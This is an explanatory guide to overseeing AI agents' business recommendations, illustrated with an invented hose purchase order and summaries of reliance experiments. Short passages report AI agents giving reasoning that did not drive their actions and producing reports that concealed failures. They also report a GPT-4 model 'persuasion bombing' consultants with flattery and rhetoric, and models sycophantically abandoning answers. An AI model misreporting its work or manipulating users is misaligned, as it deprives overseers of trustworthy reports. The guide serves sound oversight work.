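# Questioning an AI agent's recommendations: when to challenge them, how to check them and what records to keep

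## What it means to oversee an AI agent at work

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps, uses other software as its tools and often changes records itself. Most current agents are built on a large language model, the same kind of software that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Businesses now let agents propose, and sometimes make, changes to prices, orders, budgets and customer records. Someone in the business is still responsible for the result, and that person's job is to oversee the agent. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) define oversight as whatever lets people monitor, validate, intervene in or override the behaviour of an automated system.

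Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent works in a loop. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides this loop into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. A purchasing agent, for instance, reads the stock and sales records, drafts an order, reads the ordering system's reply, and goes back to the records if the reply shows a problem. The same glossary uses "action space" for the tools, permissions and systems within an agent's reach. An agent that can read the price list but not edit it may be wrong about a price, but it cannot change the price customers see.

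The loop makes an agent harder to oversee than earlier systems. Someone who used a forecasting program had one number to judge. With an agent, as Mitchell and her co-authors point out, an error at one step can carry through the rest of the plan, and the agent produces intermediate steps faster than anyone can read them. The overseer is usually also the user, who wanted the agent to save time.

### Recommending a change and making one

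When an agent only makes recommendations, the records stay the same until a person acts. The food-supply company GrubMarket introduced such an agent in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders* (2026), it drafts purchase orders from suppliers' documents, and the distributor's staff can review each draft before they create the order. This means staff can catch a wrong quantity before anything is bought.

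In *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*, Westmoreland (2026) announced new workflows for Seller Assistant, Amazon's agent for the independent businesses that sell through its store. The workflows watch a seller's business continuously, and restock products and change prices within limits the seller sets. They run even when the seller is offline, according to the French technology site Clubic's *Amazon laisse désormais une IA gérer une partie de la boutique*. The seller's permissions determine whether a workflow recommends a step or takes it, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Upgrades Seller Assistant With AI Automation, Launches Plugin For Quick And Claude*.

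Whether an AI agent waits for approval or acts on its own affects when a person can catch its mistakes. Staff who review a draft order can stop it before any money is spent. A seller whose agent changes prices overnight has to set limits beforehand and check the record afterwards, and customers may see a new price before the seller does.

How much an agent does alone is separate from how good it is at the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision and sorts agents into five levels according to the user's role; its running example keeps the same model and tools at every level. Walmart plans a similar approach for outside shopping agents. According to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (October 2026), customers can require approval for every purchase or let an agent buy alone up to a limit such as $50, $100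 or $200. A higher limit doesn't make the agent better at shopping. A business that relaxes its approval rules should therefore base that decision on the agent's results. Approval is still a question for most businesses, because most agents are not fully autonomous, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes.

### An order for 600 hoses

In an invented example, a garden supplies distributor uses an AI agent to propose purchase orders, which a human buyer approves or changes. The distributor has none of its best-selling hose in stock and expects customers to want 1,000 units in April. It usually orders 1,000, but this time the agent recommends 600.

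Each hose earns the distributor £6. If the order falls 400 short of what customers want, the missed sales cost 400 × £6, or £2,400.

This is a counterintuitive recommendation, meaning one that differs clearly from what an informed user expected. Either the number or the buyer's expectation could be wrong. A temporary worker who had never seen a hose order might approve 600 without a second look, but the buyer knows the usual figure and has reason to stop.

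The buyer could now challenge the recommendation, override it or do both. Challenging a recommendation means asking for reasons or checking evidence before accepting it, and the buyer may still order 600 afterwards. Overriding means replacing the agent's recommendation or action with one's own decision, here probably an order for 1,000. A buyer who enters 1,000 as soon as the 600 appears has overridden the agent without challenging it. Tracy Jenkin, a researcher at Queen's University in Canada, describes a better habit in Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*: "interrogate it, ask for an explanation if you don't understand it", and only then choose whether to follow the advice.

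Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. If 600 is too few and the buyer approves it, the distributor loses up to £2,400 in sales. If 600 is the right number and the buyer insists on 1,000, the distributor pays for 400 hoses it did not need for April. Both terms refer to what a person does. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) states that over-reliance is a behaviour and not a feeling, so a buyer who distrusts the agent can still over-rely on it by approving a wrong recommendation at the end of a long day.

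### Why "be more sceptical" is poor advice

Automation researchers have paired these two errors since at least 1997, when Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described misuse (relying on a machine too much) and disuse (relying on it too little) as opposite failures. An instruction that only makes people reject more recommendations will therefore reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, and the increase can be much larger than the reduction.

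Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations and 90 of them are right. A buyer who approves everything makes ten errors, all from over-reliance. Management then tells the buyer to be more sceptical, so the buyer starts rejecting one recommendation in five, but is no better at telling which ones are wrong. On average, those 20 rejections include two wrong recommendations and 18 right ones. A buyer who checks the evidence makes far fewer errors, even if a few of the checks go wrong.

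| The buyer's habit | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Rejects one in five at random | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Checks, then rejects eight wrong ones and two right ones | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If a share *w* of the recommendations is wrong and the buyer blindly rejects a share *r* of all recommendations, the buyer's error rate is *w*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *w*)*r*, or *w* + *r*(1 − 2*w*). As long as fewer than half of the recommendations are wrong, blindly rejecting more of them raises the error rate.

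Counting errors gives them all equal weight, but some often do more harm than others. If an agent is right nine times in ten, rejecting ten of its recommendations without checking them loses, on average, nine good ones to stop one bad one. That is still worth doing if accepting a bad recommendation does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that this is so in medicine, where acting on an incorrect answer may mean the wrong dose and caution is usually safe. Stock control has no such safe option. An order for 600 hoses can lose money and so can an order for 1,000, and being the familiar number does not make 1,000 the cautious choice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) warns more generally that under-reliance is studied less than over-reliance but can do as much harm.

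A laboratory experiment shows that people readily reject good advice that surprises them. Jenkin and three colleagues asked 363 business students, who knew that similar flats had rented for $110 to $170 a night, to set the nightly price of an imaginary rental flat. After each student chose a price, a human or AI adviser recommended raising or lowering it. Students could ask for an explanation before setting a final price. Those advised to lower their price were significantly less likely to accept the recommendation than those advised to raise it, although the researchers had designed every recommendation to increase expected revenue. Only half asked for an explanation, and students asked the AI adviser less often than the human one.

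That experiment contained no bad advice, so every rejection was a case of under-reliance. It could not have shown over-reliance, and a student who accepted everything blindly would have looked like the best decision-maker. The participants were also students handling a single price, and the adviser could not change any records.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured both errors in the same teams as they answered questions with help from AI systems that gave advice but changed no records. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct AI advice (under-reliance). When they started with the right answer, they abandoned it for a wrong one 1.7% of the time (over-reliance). These percentages have different bases, so comparing them doesn't show which error did more damage. Stronger teams tended to under-rely and weaker teams to over-rely, so warning every team against over-reliance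 would have made the stronger teams' under-reliance worse. Agreement also misled people. Over-reliance rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, and under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI system confirmed a team's own wrong answer.

Some staff who are told to "be more sceptical" will look harder at the evidence rather than simply refuse more often. The benefit then comes from looking harder, and a manager can ask for that directly by naming what staff should check. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the goal as people being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who goes along with everything an accurate system suggests is only complying, even though they will get good results.

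This is also why an acceptance rate is weak evidence about oversight. The careful buyer in the table accepts 90 of 100 recommendations and makes four errors. A buyer who rejects one in ten at random has the same acceptance rate but makes 18 errors on average. Amazon's *Seller Assistant* page reports that the agent has more than 230,000 users a month and that sellers accept over 90% of its recommended actions. That rate may well reflect good recommendations, but it doesn't show how carefully sellers check them.

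### Explanations, traces and audit trails

Suppliers of agents often promise "transparency", a word that covers at least three different things. An explanation is the set of reasons given for an output. A trace is the step-by-step display of an agent's actions that a user sees when reviewing its work. An audit trail is the lasting record, kept by the surrounding software, of what the agent read, did and changed, and on whose authority. Their uses and limits are as follows:

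- An explanation can point the buyer to the facts and assumptions worth checking, but it cannot show that those reasons are what actually produced the recommendation.
- A trace can show which systems the agent consulted and in what order, but it cannot show that the data in them were correct or that the agent drew the right conclusion from them.
- An audit trail can let an authorised person reconstruct afterwards what happened and who approved it, but it cannot show that the decision was a good one.

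Clubic reports that Seller Assistant gives its reasoning with each suggestion and shows sellers a small reminder under the text box to check for errors. The reminder is sensible because a wrong number can come with a fluent explanation. Mitchell and her co-authors cite research in which agents gave reasoning that did not reflect what drove their actions, or produced reports that concealed failures.

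A trace shows the buyer more directly what the agent did, but it takes time to read. Traces are long and dense and accumulate quickly, and reviewers miss errors in them. One response is to generate a shorter account from the trace. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes a method that uses only the logged steps, so that it can apply to many kinds of agent. Such an account is better grounded than the agent's own description of its motives, but it is still an explanation that someone has to check.

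The audit trail is for people who review a decision later, such as a finance manager who wants to know in May why the distributor ordered 600 hoses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during its work and afterwards. *Auditable Agents* (2026) says a sufficient record establishes what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. The record could establish all three, and show that the order complied with policy, even if the distributor needed 1,000 hoses.

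The three are most useful together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking summaries of an agent's work against the raw log of its actions. If the summary mentions a stock check and the log contains none, the buyer has good reason to distrust the summary. If the two match, the buyer knows the agent did what it reported, but still has to find out whether 600 is the right number.

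## Deciding which recommendations to question

Checking whether 600 hoses is the right order might take the buyer half an hour, and the agent may propose dozens of orders a day, so the buyer can't check them all. Most people question the recommendations that surprise them and approve the rest. How well that works depends on how often the agent is wrong and how accurate the buyer's expectations are.

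### How often a surprising recommendation is wrong

Suppose 5% of the agent's recommendations are wrong, and the buyer is surprised by 60% of the wrong ones but only 5% of the right ones. These figures are invented, but a business can estimate its own from past orders.

Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are then wrong and 950 are right. On average, 30 of the wrong ones and 47.5 of the right ones surprise the buyer. So 30 of the 77.5 surprising recommendations, or about 39%, are wrong, compared with 20 of the 922.5 that look normal, or about 2%.

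This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The rule is quickest to use with odds. Before the buyer sees a recommendation, the odds that it is wrong are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A wrong recommendation is 12 times as likely as a right one to surprise the buyer (60% against 5%), so surprise multiplies the odds by 12. They become 12 to 19, which is again a probability of 39%.

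Most of the recommendations that surprise this buyer are therefore right, but a surprising one is about 18 times as likely to be wrong as one that looks normal. That makes it worth checking rather than rejecting outright. Overriding every surprising recommendation without checking would stop 30 bad ones but also throw away 47 good ones.

The answer changes a great deal with the agent's error rate, even if the buyer's reactions stay the same:

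| Share of all recommendations that are wrong | Chance that a surprising one is wrong | Chance that an unsurprising one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 39% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 75% | 9.5% |

If an agent is wrong 20% of the time, the buyer can reasonably assume that a surprising order is a mistake until someone shows otherwise. If it is wrong 1% of the time, almost nine in ten surprising orders are right, and the buyer has probably missed something. An agent can also be reliable at restocking familiar products but poor at ordering new ones, so a single error rate for all its work may be misleading.

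The multiplier of 12 reflects the buyer's judgment, not the agent's. A temporary worker who is surprised by 60% of wrong orders and 50% of right ones has a multiplier of only 1.2. That worker's surprise raises the chance of an error from 5% to about 6%, which is hardly worth acting on.

There is some evidence that people notice bad output because it surprises them. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants, showing them each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an AI system. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Participants' ratings were further from the wrong scores than from the accurate ones. The researchers also measured how far each score violated participants' expectations, and this accounted for the whole effect of accuracy on trust and part of its effect on the ratings. But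 the errors were large and all in one direction, and participants could compare the scores with the CVs. Someone who sees only the agent's number has nothing to compare it with. Participants who received explanations stayed closer to the wrong scores.

### The errors that look normal

In the invented figures, 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations don't surprise the buyer. These are silent errors, which look plausible and set off no warning. For example, if customers will want only 700 hoses and the agent recommends the usual 1,000, the buyer has no reason to question the order. Checking surprising orders more carefully won't find any of these errors.

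The only dependable way to find errors in unsurprising recommendations is to check some that nobody suspects. Software should draw this sample at random, because a person asked to pick "any ten" will tend to pick the odd-looking ones. A small sample can be useful, but it can't prove much. If 2.2% of unsurprising recommendations are wrong, a thorough check of 50 has about a two in three chance of finding at least one error. If it finds none, an error rate of almost 6% is still possible.

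The random sample also provides the numbers for the calculation. A business that checks only surprising recommendations knows how many errors it caught but not how many it missed. Suppose its checks catch 30 errors among the surprising orders, and the random sample suggests about 20 more among the rest. The business can then estimate that the agent made about 50 errors and that checking the surprising orders caught about 60% of them.

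### What a check is worth

A check takes time, so whether to make one depends on both the chance of an error and the loss it would cause. If *p* is the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *d* the share of errors that a check finds and *L* the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation, then a check prevents an average loss of *p* × *d* × *L*. It is worth doing if that exceeds the value of the time it takes.

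Suppose a check costs £10 of the buyer's time and finds half of all errors. If a wrong hose order would lose the full £2,400, checking a surprising order saves on average 38.7% × ½ × £2,400, or about £464, and checking an unsurprising one saves about £26. Both checks save more than they cost. If only £200 is at stake, the savings fall to about £39 and £2, so only the surprising order is worth checking.

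| | £2,400 at stake | £200 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising order | £464 | £39 |
| Unsurprising order | £26 | £2 |

A business can also use the same formula to work out how much must be at stake before a check is worth its cost. For a £10 check, that is about £52 on a surprising order and about £920 on an unsurprising one.

The £10 doesn't include the cost of delay. The distributor has no hoses in stock and customers want about 33 a day, so each day the order waits could lose about £200 in earnings. A check that delays the order by a day is still worthwhile if the order is surprising, since it saves £464, but not if the order looks normal, since it saves only £26.

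Checks can also lead a buyer to reject right recommendations. Suppose this happens to one right recommendation in 20, and each such rejection costs as much as accepting a wrong one. On a surprising £2,400 order, these mistakes cost about £74 on average, which still leaves a large gain from checking. On an unsurprising order they cost about £117, far more than the £26 that the check saves. Nearly all unsurprising orders are right, so even a small rate of false alarms outweighs the benefit of catching the few wrong ones. A buyer who finds a fault in an unsurprising order should therefore confirm it before changing anything.

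### What can be undone

The £2,400 loss also depends on the distributor being unable to reverse the mistake. Suppose the supplier lets customers change an order free of charge for one day, and staff would notice half of the wrong orders within that day. The average loss from a wrong order then falls to £1,200, and the value of checking a surprising order beforehand falls to about £232. The one-day period reduces the loss only if someone looks at the order again before it ends.

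Some changes are less reversible than they seem. If the agent cuts a price overnight, staff can restore it in a few seconds, but they can't take back the sales made at the lower price. They also can't unsend an email to 5,000 customers. A change is reversible only if the business can undo its effects, not just edit the record.

This is harder when an agent works in a loop, because each step builds on the one before. Staff can delete a draft purchase order at no cost, but after the supplier has shipped the goods, the distributor may have to pay for return freight, and the agent may already have planned deliveries and promotions around the stock. The best time to check is just before a step that is hard to undo. Smaller changes that staff can fully reverse can go through at once, with a sample reviewed later.

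### When the odd advice is the best advice

The multiplier of 12 is based on the assumption that the buyer's expectations are sound. After a sudden change in conditions they may not be, and people then turn down good advice. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) showed this with a computer game in which online participants managed a virtual kitchen. The aim was to serve four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Each burger needed chopping, cooking and plating, in that order, and the player assigned each task to a virtual worker. The chef was good at cooking, the sous-chef was average at everything, and the server plated quickly but cooked slowly. Players could learn these speeds only by trying the workers out on tasks.

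After two rounds the chef left. The 1,011 players then had four rounds with only the sous-chef and the server, and the researchers randomly gave them one of three tips or no tip at all:

- "Server should cook twice" came from a machine-learning program. The program had learned the best way to play, and had then searched through simple rules for the one that would most improve on the recorded play of earlier participants.
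- "Server should cook once" was the advice that earlier players most often chose for newcomers.
- "Sous-chef should plate twice" came from a cruder program that copied frequent moves from the best play without asking which moves mattered.

The best possible time of 34 steps can be reached only if the server cooks two of the four burgers. This looks foolish, because the server needed 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef only eight. But cooking was the bottleneck, and the server's help frees the sous-chef to plate later in the game. In the last round, 19% of the players given the tip to have the server cook twice finished in 34 steps, against fewer than 1% in every other group.

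Even so, over the four rounds only 24–48% of players followed the tip to have the server cook twice, while 83–88% followed the advice to have the server cook once. The players didn't know whether a person or a program had written their tip, so a dislike of algorithms can't explain the difference. The likelier reason is that they had just learned to keep the server from cooking at all, which was the best plan when the chef was present, and cooking once departed less from that plan than cooking twice.

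The popular tip was the silent error in this game. It pointed in the right direction but did not go far enough, and nobody who followed it could reach 34 steps. Players found it natural, and those who received no tip had the server cook once about as often as those who were told to. The high acceptance rate therefore mostly reflected what people would have done anyway.

In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri examined why players rejected the better tip. They read comments from 247 players who had received it, then ran the game again with 60 new players. The most common objections were that the tip was counterintuitive, that it was hard to fit into the rest of the plan, and that following it made the round slower. One player tried the tip in the first round without the chef, took 41 steps, abandoned it, and finished each of the other rounds in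 38. Another ignored it for two rounds, got stuck at 38 steps, tried it, and finished both remaining rounds in 34.

The player who gave up had tried the advice only once, before learning how to carry it out. That is weak evidence against it, because a good recommendation can produce a bad first result when other parts of the plan have to change too. The pay scheme also discouraged experiments by rewarding quick rounds, and one player complained of receiving no bonuses while trying to follow the advice. An employer who judges a buyer on every order creates the same pressure to stick with familiar order quantities.

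Among the 60 new players, those who called the tip counterintuitive were less likely to intend to follow it in the last three rounds. The correlations were moderate (about −0.3) and can't show whether the doubt or the refusal came first. Of the players who at first thought the tip was probably flawed and did not mean to follow it, 47% still agreed afterwards that it had pointed them to ideas they would not have had. A surprising recommendation can therefore be worth a few minutes' thought even for someone who expects to reject it.

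Since the tip was always right, the kitchen experiment could show only under-reliance, and the tip came from a program that was not an AI agent. But it suggests that the buyer could quickly check whether anything has changed since they learned to expect 1,000. If a large customer has closed or a new competitor has opened nearby, the agent's number may be more current than the buyer's expectation.

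### Unwelcome surprises

People are also quicker to resist a surprising recommendation when it looks like a loss. The students in the rental-price experiment resisted when an adviser told them to lower their price, although a price cut can increase expected revenue. For example, if a flat has a 50% chance of letting at $150 a night and a 70% chance at $130, the expected revenue is $75 at the higher price and $91 at the lower one. According to Smith School of Business, the researchers attributed the resistance to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A lower price is a visible loss, and people feel a change in price more keenly than a change in the odds of letting the flat.

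The students were somewhat more willing to accept a recommendation from the AI adviser than from the human one, even when it was lower than they expected. The researchers suggest that people consider AI more competent with data. Fewer students asked the AI to explain itself, perhaps for the same reason and because they suspected they wouldn't understand the answer. Those who asked often kept their original price. The journal article on the experiment, *Explanation Seeking and Anomalous Recommendation Adherence*, likewise found that asking had a limited effect on whether people followed the advice.

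Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers reviewing requests for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to see why an AI system had rated one borrower as riskier than another, although the explanation could have revealed whether race or gender played a part. They skipped the explanation most often when their bonus depended on the loans being repaid.

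Staff left to decide for themselves what counts as surprising will therefore question recommendations that look like losses and accept equally odd ones that promise more sales. A fixed rule works better. The distributor could have its ordering software flag any order more than 25% above or below the usual quantity, so that an order for 1,400 hoses gets the same attention as one for 600.

### Unusual inputs

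A recommendation can also be worth checking because of its inputs, even if the resulting number looks reasonable. A forecasting program trained on ordinary months may make a poor forecast in a month unlike any of them. Statisticians call such a case an outlier, and a case that resembles the earlier data an inlier.

People who correct a program's forecasts should make larger changes to outliers than to inliers. In an online experiment that DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues report in *Warnings and Endorsements*, participants adjusted an AI algorithm's predictions. Those who faced a mixture of outliers and inliers changed both by amounts that were too similar. As a result, their answers were 143–176% further from the best possible prediction than the answers of participants who faced only one type.

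Suppose a program forecasts hose sales correctly in ordinary months but 200 hoses too low in a heatwave. The best adjustment is to add 200 in a heatwave and nothing in other months. A buyer who has noticed that the program sometimes forecasts too low, and so adds 100 every month, ends up with forecasts that are 100 too high in ordinary months and still 100 too low in a heatwave.

In a second experiment, the researchers displayed a warning whenever the inputs were unusual, which reduced participants' deviation from the best prediction by 35% on average. An endorsement, a message that the inputs were ordinary, reduced it by 28%, and the two together reduced it by 49%. Telling people when to leave the prediction alone therefore helped too, although businesses tend to think of alerts as a way to make people intervene. In a third experiment, the messages still worked for cases just outside the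 range of the program's training data.

About half of the deviation remained even with both messages, and the researchers knew what data had been used to train the algorithm that made the predictions. A distributor that rents an agent built on a large language model does not know its training data, but it can compare each new case with the orders the agent has already handled. Software can flag a first order from a new supplier or a weather forecast hotter than any in the sales records. It can also report that an order resembles the last 200.

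Checking for unusual inputs catches some of the errors that people miss when they question only surprising recommendations. If the agent recommends the usual 1,000 hoses just before a record heatwave, the quantity looks normal even though the weather is unusual.

### Which cases to leave to the system

The signs so far are all reasons to involve a person, but doing so sometimes makes the result worse. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a way to tell when. Participants judged whether factual statements were true or false, and OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied a probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true.

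If an AI gives a statement probability *x* of being true, someone who follows the AI will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. *V*(*x*) is the share of statements that people judge correctly when they can see *x* and also do their own research. A person should decide if *V*(*x*) is higher than the accuracy of following the AI, and the AI should decide alone if it is lower.

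To measure *V*(*x*), the researchers had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each. When the AI was at 50%, no better than a coin toss, people got 62% right. But when the AI's score was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had just followed it. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and to send the rest to people. A second experiment tested this policy and several others:

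| Who decides | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's score | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's score | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, people with its score otherwise | 74.9% |

People who saw the AI's score on every statement did slightly worse than the AI alone, mainly because they were overconfident in their own findings. In the first experiment, 29% of the statements that participants reported as definitely false were true. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided. Almost all of the gain came from dividing the statements well between people and the AI. Hiding the AI's score from the people who judged the uncertain statements lowered accuracy only to 74.7%.

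A better AI system leaves less for people to add. In August 2026 Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model that summer, replaced GPT-4o. The share of statements that should go to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain from involving people, compared with letting the AI decide everything, would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. These predictions combine the new model's scores with the earlier participants' behaviour, and assume that people would respond to a given score as they did before.

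Whether a 0.4-point improvement is worthwhile depends on how much an error costs. For every 1,000 decisions, a business would pay for 139 human judgements to avoid about four errors, or roughly 35 judgements per error. At £10 per judgement, avoiding one error costs about £350, which is reasonable if the error would cost £2,400 but too much if it would cost £200.

This can't be applied directly to purchase orders, for two reasons. The experiment counted every error equally, so a confidence rule copied from it could let the most expensive order of the year through without review. The method can accommodate other objectives, so a business could weight errors by their cost. The rule also needs calibrated scores, and recommendations that an agent marks "90% confident" may not be right 90% of the time. Before using the agent's confidence as a reason to skip checks, the distributor would have to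 group past orders by the confidence the agent expressed and count how many in each group turned out well.

Participants also worked from public information about statements on neutral subjects. The buyer at the distributor talks to customers and suppliers every day and may know things that aren't in any record.

### The broken leg

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and described a case in which a person should clearly overrule the formula. If a formula predicts from a professor's habits that the professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction.

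The broken-leg case is convincing because the fact is certain, it settles the question on its own, and the formula can't take it into account. Broken legs are also too rare for the formula to have learned about them from past cinema visits. A buyer's feeling that April will be a good month has none of these qualities. Meehl himself argued in 1989, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and make more harmful changes than helpful ones.

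Before questioning a recommendation, a buyer can name the fact behind the doubt and confirm that the agent did not have it. Suppose a landscaping firm has told the buyer by telephone that it will need 400 extra hoses in April. If nobody has entered this in any system, the buyer has a decisive fact that the agent lacks. If a colleague has entered it, the agent may already have counted those hoses, and adding 400 to the order could count them twice. The buyer can check the trace to see whether the agent read the entry.

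Meehl's formula had a fixed set of inputs, but staff can give an agent the missing fact, or access to the system that holds it, and ask for a new recommendation. The buyer may also be the one missing a fact. The agent may have read an entry in a system that the buyer seldom opens, and the surprising number then reflects that entry.

### Triggers for a challenge

The distributor can turn all this into a short list of triggers, any one of which justifies a challenge. The order matters when time is short. A missing fact comes first because it can settle the question in seconds and applies to normal-looking recommendations as well as odd ones. Surprise comes late because it depends most on the person. The amounts below come from the invented figures for a £10 check, and each business should work out its own.

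1. Missing facts. Somebody can name a decisive fact and has confirmed that it is not among the records the agent used.
2. Unusual inputs. The season, supplier, price or customer lies outside anything the agent has handled before. Software can flag this automatically, and it should also report when the inputs are ordinary. A low confidence score belongs here too, if the business has calibrated it.
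3. High or irreversible stakes. A mistake would cost more than about £920, or the next step is one that nobody can fully undo. In the second case the check has to come before the step.
4. Surprise. The recommendation differs from the usual figure by more than a set percentage in either direction, and at least £50 or so is at stake. The hose order qualifies here as well as under high stakes.
5. Random sample. Software draws a small number of recommendations from those that no other trigger has caught. If this sample turns up more errors than expected, the agent's error rate is higher than the business assumed, and the thresholds for stakes and surprise should come down.

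## Asking the agent to justify itself

The hose order meets two of the distributor's triggers, high stakes and surprise, so the buyer challenges it. The easiest first step is to ask the agent to justify the number, which takes a minute and can give the buyer a few claims to look up. The reply can't settle the matter, because the same system produced both the number and the reasons for it.

### Five questions

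To get facts, the buyer can ask the five narrower questions below instead of the more natural "Why did you recommend 600?", which invites a polished argument. The five work best in this order because the buyer can use each answer in the next question.

The buyer first asks, "What data did you use, and how old is it?" because good reasoning can't correct a number based on outdated records. The buyer can also check the answer against the trace in seconds. The agent replies that it used this morning's stock count (zero), sales from the last three Aprils, and last night's list of incoming deliveries. If the stock count were two weeks old, the buyer could stop here and ask for a new calculation.

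The second question is "Which fact has the most effect on the result?" Explanations often list several factors without showing which one matters most. The agent replies that 400 hoses are already in transit from the supplier. Like the buyer, it expects customers to want 1,000 in April, so it subtracted 400 and recommended 600. The disagreement now depends on one shipment, which the buyer can look up. A reply such as "demand patterns favour a more conservative order" would have given the buyer nothing to check.

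"What did you assume?" covers whatever the agent treated as true without a record to support it. Here it assumed that the 400 hoses are the right model, that nobody has promised them to a customer and that they will arrive in time. The buyer can work out the deadline. At about 33 sales a day, the 600 hoses in stock on 1 April will last 18 days, so the shipment must be on sale by 19 April. If it goes on sale on 25 April, the distributor has no hoses for six days and misses about 200 sales, worth £1,200.

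Asking "What would change your answer?" shows how much the recommendation depends on each fact. The agent replies that the order should rise by one for every hose missing from the shipment, and that April demand of 1,200 would raise it to 800. A reply of "nothing" should worry the buyer, since every order depends on something. The buyer can test the agent's claim about the shipment by asking for a draft calculation with no hoses in transit. If the answer is still 600, the recommendation did not depend on the shipment.

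The last question is "What did you look for and not find?" An explanation usually covers the records an agent found, but a missing record can matter just as much, especially if the agent assumed that no record of something meant there was none. The agent replies that it found no confirmed arrival date, only the supplier's estimate of 12 April, which leaves a week to spare. It also found no unusually large customer orders for April. If the buyer has taken a telephone order like the landscaping firm's, this answer shows that the agent didn't take it into account.

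### When the agent argues harder

Pressing an agent for reasons can make its replies more persuasive without making them more accurate. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and examined how the model replied when consultants tried to check its suggestions.

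The model's replies escalated in three stages. At first it added statistics and other information to support its original conclusion. When consultants pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised transparency, but kept the conclusion. If they persisted, it combined claims about its credibility, logical arguments and attempts at rapport, until the exchange resembled a sales pitch. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

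Walsh puts the study's sample at 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts it at 244. The 72 may be a subset of the 244, because Walsh describes them as consultants who tried to validate the model's output, but neither writer explains the difference.

The study also used an old model, which the commentator Stephen Downes identifies as the 2023 version of GPT-4. Downes questions whether the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, a model that defended its recommendation was not necessarily defending a mistake. The study is therefore better evidence of a pattern to watch for than of how often current agents follow it.

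Part of the pattern does appear in newer models. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) questioned 14 models, ranging from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They challenged each answer with prepared lines, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false", and collected 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, although they validated the user in 85%. A third of the replies contained an apology, and in 59% of those replies the model still kept its original claim.

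These figures describe how the models replied, not whether their original claims were right. A model should keep a claim that is correct. But a buyer who reads "You're right, I apologise for the confusion" can't assume that the agent has changed the order, and should check the number.

The buyer can also ignore the tone of each reply and count the new facts in it. A shipment reference is a new fact that someone can look up, but a paragraph about how carefully the agent analysed the data is not. If two replies in a row contain no new facts, there is little point in asking a third time.

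### When the agent gives way

A challenge can also make a model abandon a right answer. This is one form of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In 2023 Philippe Laban and colleagues found that asking "Are you sure?" made models reverse about 46% of their answers. Newer results vary widely by model. In the tests by Alnasser and colleagues, GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small, older DeepSeek model dropped it in 40%. Some of the dropped claims may have been wrong, in which case the models were right to drop them.

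Judging whether a challenge helps requires counting the wrong answers the model corrects and the right ones it abandons. Lee (2026) counted both in *Room to Reconsider*, using four small open models and multiple-choice questions. The study followed each answer with the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", which contains no information about the question. One of the models, Qwen3-4B, initially answered 66% of 1,000 exam questions correctly. When it had room for a long reply to the challenge, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points.

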